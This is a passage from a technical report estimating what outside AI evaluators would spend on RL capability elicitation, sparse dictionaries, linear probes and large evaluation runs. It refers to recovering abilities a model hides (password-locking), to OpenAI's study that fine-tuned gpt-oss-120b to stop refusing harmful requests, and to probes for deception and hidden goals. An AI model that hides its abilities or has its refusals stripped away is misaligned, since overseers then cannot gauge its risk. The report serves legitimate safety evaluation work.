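LoRA, which trains a small addition to a frozen model, reduces computation less here than in supervised fine-tuning. It removes about a third of the training work but none of the generation, so the total falls by only 11%, to about 11,400 GPU-hours. Its main benefit is still that it needs less memory. The LoRA run would take 15 days on 32 H100s, roughly the minimum with uncompressed weights, while full fine-tuning would take 64 hours on 200 H100s. Both times assume that the same GPUs alternate between generation and training, and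 that they have enough memory left to keep many long rollouts going at once, though 32 H100s may not have enough.

The difference in compute between supervised fine-tuning and RL is smaller when developers train their own models, because they use far more examples than elicitation needs. *Glasseek* (2026) lists 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of RL for the same 9-billion-parameter model. RL can even use less compute than supervised fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and only 763 for the released model's 40-step RL run.

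An evaluator who only wants to recover an ability the model is hiding may also need much less than 12,800 GPU-hours. Improving a model's skill at a hard task takes thousands of steps, but the password-locking study in the previous section used 50 rounds of 640 attempts and trained on the best 64 from each. With 30,000 tokens per attempt, that would take about 560 GPU-hours on the reference model and cost $1,700.

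### Longer tasks, failed runs and repeats

The compute needed rises at least in proportion to rollout length. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, the worked example needs 42,700 GPU-hours by the simple rule. Attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, adds about 43% to the arithmetic at that length, which brings the total to about 61,000 GPU-hours. At 30,000 tokens, it adds 13%.

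Tools can add even more. The agents in *Glasseek* learned to answer questions by searching, with 128 rollouts per step for 100 steps. Training took 7.2 minutes of GPU time per rollout. The worked example allows 1.5 minutes, even though its model has more than five times as many active parameters. The type of GPU may explain some of the difference, but long search sessions and waiting for results probably explain more.

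Runs also sometimes fail because RL systems generally use one program to generate text and another to train, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can grow large by sending a token to different experts. With the standard method, this mismatch grew quickly and made the training of Ring-1T unstable. The developers fixed this by ignoring tokens on which the two programs disagreed too much. The Chinese company MiniMax had a similar problem with its model M1, where a difference in numerical precision kept the scores from improving until the team found it (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on open training software for models of this size, also warns that the mismatch can make the training objective invalid.

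Developers don't always publish how much compute their failed runs used. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that the main RL stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 (46% more) including failed attempts, but the GPU-hours reported in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

Comparing different settings can use more compute than failed runs do. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of how honestly language models bargain, each final RL run took up to 192 GPU-hours. The whole project took about 3,000, nearly 16 times as much, because the researchers trained several versions and discarded their early runs.

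This table applies these figures to the reference model, leaving out the extra cost of attention:

| Plan | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a hidden ability (50 rounds, best 64 of 640) | 560 | $1,700 |
| Worked example, stopped after 100 steps | 1,280 | $3,800 |
| Worked example, 1,000 steps | 12,800 | $38,400 |
| 1,000 steps with 100,000-token rollouts | 42,700 | $128,000 |
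| Three 1,000-step runs, plus 46% for failures | 55,900 | $168,000 |
| Project costing 16 times one 1,000-step run | about 200,000 | about $600,000 |

### What published runs cost

DeepSeek and MiniMax have published the cost of RL on models not much smaller than the reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the RL run for R1-Zero, the first version of the model, took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between processors. The later stages brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks (about 258,000 GPU-hours) and reported a rental cost of $534,700.

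For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers trained smaller models for a long time to find out how scores improve with more RL.

| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours for one run | Compared with the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (estimate) | 50 billion | 12,800 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 37 billion | 101,000 | 8 times |
| MiniMax-M1 | 45.9 billion | 258,000 | 20 times |
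| Scaling study, mixture-of-experts model | 17 billion | 50,000 | 4 times |
| Scaling study, 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 100,000 | 8 times |

The real runs are larger mainly because they were meant to develop new abilities. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, about ten times as many as in the worked example. Ring-1T used 3,840 rollouts per step instead of 512. If its rollouts averaged 30,000 tokens, 1,000 steps would take 96,000 GPU-hours at the speeds assumed here.

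But R1-Zero's training run also suggests that those speeds are too high. It had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or 5.3 million rollouts in total, and used an average of 68 seconds of GPU time on each. At the speeds in this report, a model with 37 billion active parameters could generate and train on about 31,000 tokens in that time. The actual rollouts must have been much shorter on average, because the limit was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and DeepSeek describes the model's reasoning as hundreds to thousands of tokens long. If the average was 10,000 tokens, each token took about three times as much GPU time as the estimate assumes.

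Commercial prices for generating text suggest that busy processors can work several times faster than assumed here, but RL doesn't keep them busy, so the DeepSeek figure is probably the better guide. An evaluator planning the worked example should allow for up to about 40,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000.

An evaluator could use the scaling study's method to estimate how much higher a score would go with more training, without paying for a full run. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. But the scores came from held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions, so the curve is less informative about performance on other tasks.

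Even the full cost of the final training run can be a small part of a project's total cost. Thomson Reuters used full fine-tuning, including RL, on an open model with 397 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues put the GPU cost of the final run at under $450,000 and the total development cost at about $40 million. The total includes staff, subject experts, outside suppliers and research the company can reuse, so it is far more than an evaluator would need for one elicitation study.

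### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study.

The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and used RL to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They used the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They then compared the trained model with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety framework.

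The study assumed an adversary with technical skill, good RL software and a "high compute budget (e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours)". At $3 per GPU-hour, a budget of $1 million to just under $10 million buys between 333,000 and 3.3 million GPU-hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used lower on-demand rates of $2.49 to $2.69 from the cloud company RunPod, at which $1 million buys about 370,000 to 400,000 GPU-hours.

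Even $1 million, the lowest seven-figure budget, would pay for 26 runs of the worked example on the reference model, or eight if each run costs three times the estimate. It would also pay for about 1.3 times the compute MiniMax used for its RL run. The same budget would pay for many more runs on gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters, a tenth as many as the reference model. This is enough for a large research project with many failed runs and repeated settings. However, OpenAI assumed this budget for an adversary, and may have spent more or less on the study itself.

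Overall, the tuned model did worse than o3. Its scores rose on many of the biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing to answer, but the cybersecurity training made little difference. On four more biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was at best slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

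Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their limited training data and simple tools may have led them to underestimate what the model could do. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison probably understates what those could do. The cybersecurity result suggests that compute was not the main obstacle, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL training before the study and most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time. An outside evaluator may find that further RL adds little to a model that its developer has already trained heavily with RL.

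### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to assess the method during the study. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier test of the method on a different model, o4-mini, and then met the researchers to ask questions. It did not run any of the training. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

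METR made 17 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, apparently because METR regarded one of the nine as only partly addressed.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. Each recommendation had to address catastrophic risk, either elicit more of the model's abilities or add tests, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is just under three weeks, about as long as MiniMax's full RL run took on 512 processors, so the limit excluded any proposal for another run of that length. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights.

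METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

A review like this can find mistakes and omissions in the method. For example, METR asked for further checks on one of the biology tests, and OpenAI corrected a version that had made models look better than they were and reran all the models. Reviewers can also judge whether the training data suits the tests, whether the researchers tried the obvious ways to raise the score, and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results.

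It can't establish that the reported score is close to the most the model can do. A poor learning rate or a fault in the scoring program can stop RL from improving a model, and this may look just like a real limit on the model's ability. Checking for this requires at least the training records and the tuned model, and the surest test is to repeat part of the training with different settings. At the scale of the worked example, one more run on the reference model would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

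METR also couldn't determine whether the scores were low enough to meet OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

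## Estimating the cost of training sparse dictionaries

Evaluators can fine-tune a model, with or without reinforcement learning, to find out what it can do, and use a sparse dictionary to help them see what happens inside the model as it does so.

Training a large dictionary for one layer of the reference model takes about 55,000 GPU-hours with straightforward methods and costs about $164,000. Training dictionaries this large for all 60 layers would take about 3.1 million GPU-hours. A much smaller dictionary for one layer can cost as little as $1,000 to $2,000, but it misses more of what the model represents.

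### What a sparse dictionary is

At each layer, the reference model computes a vector of 7,168 numbers for every token. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little. Dictionary training assumes that the vector is the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. One feature might represent French text and another division.

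The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version they trained at OpenAI:

z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the vector of activations for one token, with d numbers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The encoder, W_enc, is a table with one row for each of the n features. Multiplying it by x (after subtracting a learned offset b) gives every feature a score.
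2. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero. The result is z.
3. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction for each feature. Adding up the directions of the k remaining features, each multiplied by its score, gives x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts both tables to make the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible.

A dictionary with 16 million features and k = 32 has to rebuild the 7,168 numbers in each activation vector from 32 features. This is possible only if the features match patterns that recur in the activations.

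Other versions differ in how they keep z sparse. Older ones set only negative scores to zero and add a penalty, λ × the sum of the scores, to the loss. That penalty also lowers the scores of features that should be active. Google DeepMind's dictionaries instead give each feature its own learned threshold and penalise the number of active features. These versions all have the same two tables, so the estimates below apply to all of them.

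### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model. A transcoder describes a step of its computation. It reads the activations just before a layer's feed-forward part (in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts) and predicts what comes out:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖²

where y is the real output and ŷ the transcoder's prediction. This makes it easier to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. The tables have the same dimensions as an autoencoder's, so training costs about the same. Some transcoders also have a direct link from input to output, which handles the simplest part of the computation. On the reference model this would add 51 million parameters, very few compared with the dictionary itself.

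A cross-layer transcoder covers many layers. Each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent something the model carries through many layers, whereas separate dictionaries for each layer would each contain a copy of it.

A cross-layer transcoder has far more parameters than a set of separate per-layer transcoders. For a 60-layer model, separate transcoders have 60 encoder tables and 60 decoder tables. A cross-layer transcoder also has 60 encoder tables, but it has 1,830 decoder tables because each layer needs one for itself and one for every later layer. With 131,000 features per layer, it would have about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than the reference model. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of 355 H100s.

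*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind handled the computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders. The team skipped the arithmetic for inactive features, so the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. It also split the decoder tables across many processors and started from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders only for models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For larger models, it trained combined dictionaries on four layers.

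### One layer of the reference model

The worked example is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens, the same numbers Gao and colleagues used for one layer of GPT-4. The cost has three parts.

**Collecting activations.** The model processes existing text, and software saves the activations from the chosen layer. At 93 GPU-hours per billion tokens, processing 40 billion tokens takes about 3,700 GPU-hours and costs about $11,100.

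**Storing them.** Each token has 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, or 14,336 bytes. For 40 billion tokens this comes to about 570 TB.

**Training the dictionary.** The two tables have 2 × n × d parameters:

2 × 16 million × 7,168 = 229 billion

Training takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, if the processors do the full multiplication for every feature:

6 × 229 billion × 40 billion = 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

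At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, this takes 51,000 GPU-hours and costs $153,000.

Collection costs the same for any number of layers, because one pass through the text yields the activations of all 60, but storage and training costs grow with each layer added. All 60 layers would need about 34 PB of storage and about 3.1 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $9.2 million. The 60 dictionaries would have 13.8 trillion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as the model.

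The training text has to contain whatever the evaluator wants to study. Ordinary web pages take no compute to generate, but an evaluator studying how a model reasons or acts as an agent needs text written by the model itself. Generating that text takes 556 GPU-hours per billion tokens, six times as much as collecting activations from it. If the model wrote all 40 billion tokens, generation would add 22,200 GPU-hours. McDougall and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training on ordinary text first and then adjusting the dictionaries on a smaller set of chat responses.

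### Why width matters more than parameter count

The training formula uses the number of features, the width of the model and the number of tokens. It omits the model's parameter count because the dictionary is trained on activations already saved to disk, without running the model again.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page lists 117 billion parameters (5.1 billion active) for the larger of its two models and 21 billion (3.6 billion active) for the smaller. OpenAI gives the width of both as 2,880, so the dictionary in the worked example would take about 20,500 GPU-hours to train on either. Only collection would differ, at about 380 GPU-hours for the larger model and 270 for the smaller.

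Model size affects the cost indirectly. Larger models are usually wider, and they probably represent more concepts. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active features, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed dictionaries with more features to reach the same error. They also found that the number of training tokens needed before a dictionary stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is its number of features. A dictionary with ten times as many features therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much arithmetic.

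By this standard, 40 billion tokens were too few even for GPT-4, since OpenAI did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary until it stopped improving. A dictionary that captures most of what a trillion-parameter model represents could take much more compute than the worked example, but nobody knows how many features it would need.

For small dictionaries, collecting activations takes more compute than training the dictionary. With one layer and full multiplication, the two take the same amount of compute at about 1.2 million features on the reference model. Below that size, the model's active parameters affect total compute more than its width does. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*, so collecting activations from it would take about twice as many GPU-hours as on the reference model.

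### Memory

A dictionary this large no longer fits on one machine. Training its 229 billion parameters takes 3.7 TB of memory at 16 bytes each, which fills 46 H100s.

The scores also take up memory, because the encoder calculates one for every feature and every token before TopK discards nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on batches of 131,072 tokens and split their dictionary 512 ways. With 16 million features and two bytes per score, the scores for one batch take up 4.2 TB. This brings the total to about 7.9 TB, which requires 13 machines with eight H100s each. Smaller batches need less memory, but the processors then spend more of their time exchanging data.

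One machine with 640 GB of memory can train a dictionary of up to about 2.8 million features if batches are small. A dictionary with 131,000 features needs 30 GB plus memory for its scores, and fits on one H100. The evaluator needs several machines to run the reference model while collecting activations, but can return those machines before training starts.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Most of the arithmetic in the worked example is multiplication by zero. The encoder and decoder each need one large multiplication for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, or six in all. Only the encoder's forward multiplication has to cover every feature, because it determines which ones are active. The other five can skip the inactive features, whose scores are zero.

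Gao and colleagues wrote special routines called sparse kernels to do this. In theory, these could cut training time by up to a factor of six, from 51,000 to 8,500 GPU-hours. In practice, the encoder's forward multiplication did account for much of the remaining work. The team also warns that a simple implementation can be ten times slower than its own at the largest sizes. An evaluator without an engineer who can write or adapt such routines should budget for at least 51,000 GPU-hours.

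An evaluator can also train fewer features or cover only a few layers. McDougall and colleagues chose layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model for their widest dictionaries. On the reference model, these would be layers 15, 30, 39 and 51. OpenAI used a single layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not so late that those features only concern the next word.

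The table shows what these choices save. The first figures assume that nothing goes wrong and that one run is enough.

| Plan for the reference model | Collecting (GPU-hours) | Training (GPU-hours) | Cost at $3 an hour | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 131,000 features, 3 billion tokens | 280 | 30 | $930 | 43 TB |
| One layer, 1 million features, 16 billion tokens | 1,480 | 1,270 | $8,300 | 230 TB |
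| All 60 layers, 131,000 features, 8 billion tokens | 740 | 5,010 | $17,300 | 6.9 PB |
| Four layers, 1 million features, 16 billion tokens | 1,480 | 5,100 | $19,700 | 920 TB |
| One layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens, sparse kernels | 3,700 | 8,500 | $36,600 | 570 TB |
| The same with full multiplication | 3,700 | 51,000 | $164,000 | 570 TB |
| All 60 layers, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens, sparse kernels | 3,700 | 510,000 | $1.5 million | 34 PB |
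| The same with full multiplication | 3,700 | 3.06 million | $9.2 million | 34 PB |

Training fewer features or covering only one layer saves compute but limits what an evaluator can learn. A dictionary with fewer features tends to merge related concepts or leave out rare ones, which may be the ones a safety evaluator is looking for. If the dictionary covers only one layer, the evaluator can see that a concept is active but not how the model arrived at it. Training a suite of small dictionaries for every layer takes about half as much compute as training one very large dictionary with sparse kernels, and the suite is better suited to tracing a computation.

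### Storing activations or collecting them again

The table leaves out storage costs, which can be the largest expense. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, close to list prices for standard cloud storage, keeping one layer's activations for 40 billion tokens costs about $11,500 a month. Running the model again to collect them costs $11,100. Both costs are proportional to the number of tokens, so a month of storage for one layer costs about as much as rerunning the model for a dataset of any size.

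For all 60 layers, the same 34 PB would cost $690,000 a month, and a second collection would still cost $11,100.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for Google DeepMind in *Gemma Scope*. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than collecting them once more. Storing them also let the team retrain a dictionary whenever it wanted to try a different setting. They add that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. Google owns its disks, so an outside evaluator paying retail prices should do its own calculation.

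Alternatively, the evaluator can collect activations for a billion tokens, train on them, delete them and collect the next billion. This needs at most 14 TB of disk space for one layer. Training works better when neighbouring tokens come from different documents, but the evaluator doesn't have to shuffle the whole dataset at once. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only about a million activations at a time, which would take up 14 GB for one layer of the reference model. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference but didn't test this.

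To try five settings, an evaluator who works in portions must either repeat the collection or train all five dictionaries on each portion before deleting it.

Reading stored activations from disk fast enough can also be a problem. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second to keep a single training job busy on Gemma 2 9B. On the reference model, eight H100s training a dictionary with 131,000 features would read about 3 GB per second. Larger dictionaries need less bandwidth because each token takes longer to process. With 16 million features and full multiplication, 104 H100s would read only about 325 MB per second.

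### How the estimates compare with Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of small open models. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Most layers have separate autoencoders for the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the combined result.

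Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used over 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of this is 6.3 × 10²². Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the project's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of this is 6.5 × 10²². Both comparisons therefore give a total of roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP.

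A bottom-up estimate using this report's method gives about the same result. The project trained dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million features on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Applying the training formula to one version of every dictionary in the project's table gives about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. DeepMind released an average of about five versions of each, with different numbers of active features, for a total of over 2,000, which brings the estimate to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The match is closer than should be expected from such a rough method, since the sum leaves out any discarded runs.

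One timing also supports the formula. Eight of Google's TPUv3 processors took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens with 131,000 features. If the dictionary was trained on Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, the formula gives 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second across the eight processors. DeepMind puts this at 50.8% of their peak speed, which implies a peak of about 126 trillion FLOP per second per processor, close to Google's rated 123 trillion. DeepMind's utilisation is well above the 30% assumed for the reference model, so a team with similar engineering could train dictionaries for noticeably less than estimated here.

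The project stored about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations, using four bytes per number, twice as many as assumed for the reference model. For 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 104 TiB, and the paper reports about 100 TiB.

Training one dictionary with 16 million features on the reference model takes 5.5 × 10²² FLOP with full multiplication. That is nearly as much compute as all 2,000 dictionaries in Gemma Scope took, on much smaller models.

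### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger set of sparse dictionaries for Gemma 3, whose five sizes run from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 PB of data and trained dictionaries with more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

That is about five times the storage of the first project, even though the largest model is no larger. The new set covers every layer of all five models, adds transcoders throughout, and includes separate versions for the chat models. Storage depends on the number of places where the team reads activations, the width at each place and the number of tokens. Storing activations from the reference model for 40 billion tokens would take about 206 PB if the team read three places per layer and used four bytes per number, as DeepMind did.

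Five dictionaries of 16 million features each on the reference model would have more parameters than all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 combined. DeepMind's dictionaries have at most 1 million features each, and most have far fewer.

Outside evaluators don't need a project on this scale to study one behaviour. DeepMind built both sets of dictionaries so that other researchers would not have to train their own. But the largest model that either set covers has 27 billion parameters, so an evaluator studying a trillion-parameter model can't use them directly.

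### The dictionaries of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both trained very large dictionaries on their own models in 2024. The two projects show that training a dictionary can waste a lot of compute, and that the dictionary can still miss much of what the model represents.

Some features stop activating early in training and never recover, but they still waste memory and, without sparse kernels, arithmetic. Gao and colleagues report that Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only 12 million were still in use at the end. In Gao and colleagues' own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features became inactive.

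OpenAI reduced the share of dead features to 7% in its GPT-4 dictionary with two changes. It started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and decoder, and it added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The second loss adds only about 10% to the computation. If two-thirds of the features in the worked example died, the evaluator would pay $164,000 for a dictionary of about 5 million working features.

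To see how much the dictionary missed, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructed ones and measured how well the model predicted text. GPT-4 then did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute, so even with 16 million features, the dictionary left out a lot that the model was using. The researchers also found that many features, particularly in GPT-4, still responded to several unrelated things. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they note may be too short to contain the model's most interesting behaviour.

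### Dictionaries for open models above 100 billion parameters

The company Goodfire has trained dictionaries on two open models of this size. In 2025 it released two for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one trained using general reasoning text and the other using mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public dictionaries for any model of that size. Both cover only layer 37, as the title of Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* indicates. Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, the company also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. An evaluator can search these without GPUs.

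Goodfire has since trained a dictionary on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, and its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives measurements for checking the estimate for collecting activations. The company modified a model-serving program to save activations, and collected them from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten machines would finish in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,430 at the price assumed here. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

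The activations took about 33 TB after compression. Without compression, they would have taken 43 TB, because Kimi K2 Thinking has the same width as the reference model.

The speed was lower than assumed here. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, according to AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). At 1,750 tokens per second for each GPU, this comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 11% of an H100's peak. The post doesn't name the type of GPU, and utilisation would be lower on a faster one. At 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, collecting 40 billion tokens from the reference model would take 9,900 GPU-hours instead of 3,700.

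The difference hardly matters for the largest plans in the table above, but it would raise the cheapest plan's total from $930 to about $2,300, because nearly all of that plan's cost is collection.

Most other recent dictionaries are for smaller models:

- Goodfire also released dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, as Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains.
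- Qwen-Scope, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers seven Qwen models. Alibaba Cloud says the team trained its dictionaries on 0.5 billion tokens, an eightieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The largest of the seven has 35 billion parameters, according to *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*.
- *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, using only programming text. Each dictionary has 40,960 features and trained on 110 million tokens. By the formulas used here, the whole set would take about 22 GPU-hours, or $66.

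The last of these shows how cheap a dictionary can be when the evaluator is interested in one kind of text. Applying the same approach to all 60 layers of the reference model, with 57,000 features per layer and a billion tokens, would take about 370 GPU-hours and cost $1,100. The resulting dictionaries would probably miss anything that rarely occurs in that kind of text.

### What a linear probe costs

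A linear probe is a much simpler way to read a model's activations. It looks for one concept that the evaluator has chosen in advance:

score = w · x + c

where w is a list of 7,168 weights and c is a constant. A high score means that the concept is probably present. To find w, the evaluator collects examples with and without the concept, such as honest and deceptive answers, runs them through the model, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups.

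Running 10,000 labelled examples of 2,000 tokens each through the reference model takes about 1.9 GPU-hours and costs less than $6, or about $15 at Goodfire's measured speed. Storing one vector per example from every layer takes 8.6 GB, and an ordinary laptop can train all 60 probes. Writing and checking the examples will almost certainly cost more than the computation.

The probe still needs activations from a running copy of the model, which the evaluator must either load itself or access through a service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric.

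Dictionaries also take more compute than probes to use after training. Applying a probe to new text takes about 14,000 FLOP per token, which is negligible. For a dictionary with 16 million features, calculating the feature scores alone takes 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, more than twice as much as running the reference model. The dictionary also needs 459 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter.

Someone also has to work out what the features mean. McDougall and colleagues automated this by showing a language model passages that did and did not activate a feature, asking for an explanation, and testing whether the explanation predicted which other passages would activate it. If this takes 4,000 tokens per feature, 16 million features take 64 billion tokens. Reading them with the reference model would take 5,900 GPU-hours, though a smaller model could do it in fewer. Explaining only the features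 that are active on the texts under study would also take less compute.

### The dispute over whether dictionaries are worth it

According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and made further work on them a lower priority. If a $6 probe detects deception better than a $164,000 dictionary, an evaluator with a limited budget has little reason to train the dictionary.

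*AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, reports a similar result for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. Neuronpedia, a site where people can browse dictionaries, lists the benchmark alongside them.

Earlier evidence for dictionaries came from an easier comparison. Gao and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries contained features for 61 known concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text. The best single feature did better than the best single number in the raw activations. But a linear probe can combine all the numbers, so this doesn't show that a dictionary beats a probe.

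Supporters of dictionaries accept part of the criticism. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wrote in its post on R1 that sparse autoencoders have known limitations and don't solve the whole problem of understanding a model, but remain a central tool for studying how models work. Its dictionaries for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking let the company steer the models' reasoning, in one case making R1 think for less time before answering. This shows that some features affect what the models do, but it doesn't show that a simpler method would have failed.

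Alibaba claims in the *Qwen-Scope* summary that Qwen-Scope's features can classify toxic text with an F1 score above 0.90 (out of 1) and helped halve the rate at which a model switched languages by mistake. The classification score supports using dictionaries only if a probe does worse on the same data.

DeepMind also kept working on dictionaries, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results. McDougall and colleagues say they released it because other researchers were using sparse autoencoders to study how models produce complex behaviour. They are less interested than before in inventing new kinds of dictionary, and they still list as an open problem whether dictionaries can compete with simple methods on any practical tasks.

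Much of the disagreement arises because probes and dictionaries serve different purposes. With a probe, an evaluator can find only what they thought to look for and can illustrate with examples. A dictionary needs no labels and may reveal something unexpected, such as a feature for being tested that is active while the model answers an ordinary question. According to the wiki, DeepMind's tasks were ones where a probe is available, and the probe performed better on them. It is less clear whether a dictionary reliably reveals hidden goals that nobody suspected. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use Gemma Scope 2 to answer this question, among others.

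This is a reason for an outside evaluator to start with probes for any concept it can define. An evaluator searching for the unexpected can use a public dictionary at no training cost, and DeepMind's results with chat models suggest that adjusting an existing dictionary is easier than training a new one. If none exists for the model, training a dictionary of up to a million features on one layer costs $8,300 or less at the speeds assumed here, which is a reasonable amount to spend on finding out whether the method helps. The case for spending $1.5 million or more on very large dictionaries for every layer is weak until someone shows that they find things cheaper methods miss.

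## Estimating large evaluation runs and repeated experiments

Testing a model involves no training and no access to its activations, but it can take just as much compute. The number of tokens is a product of five factors:

tokens = model versions × conditions × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can process millions of tokens in one attempt. It may solve a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators need to run each task several times. If they change the prompt or the model, they have to repeat all the runs.

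A single run of 100 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, uses 10 billion tokens. On the reference model, the run takes up to about 5,600 GPU-hours. On OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it costs about $46,000 with caching and $120,000 without.

### How much the token budget matters

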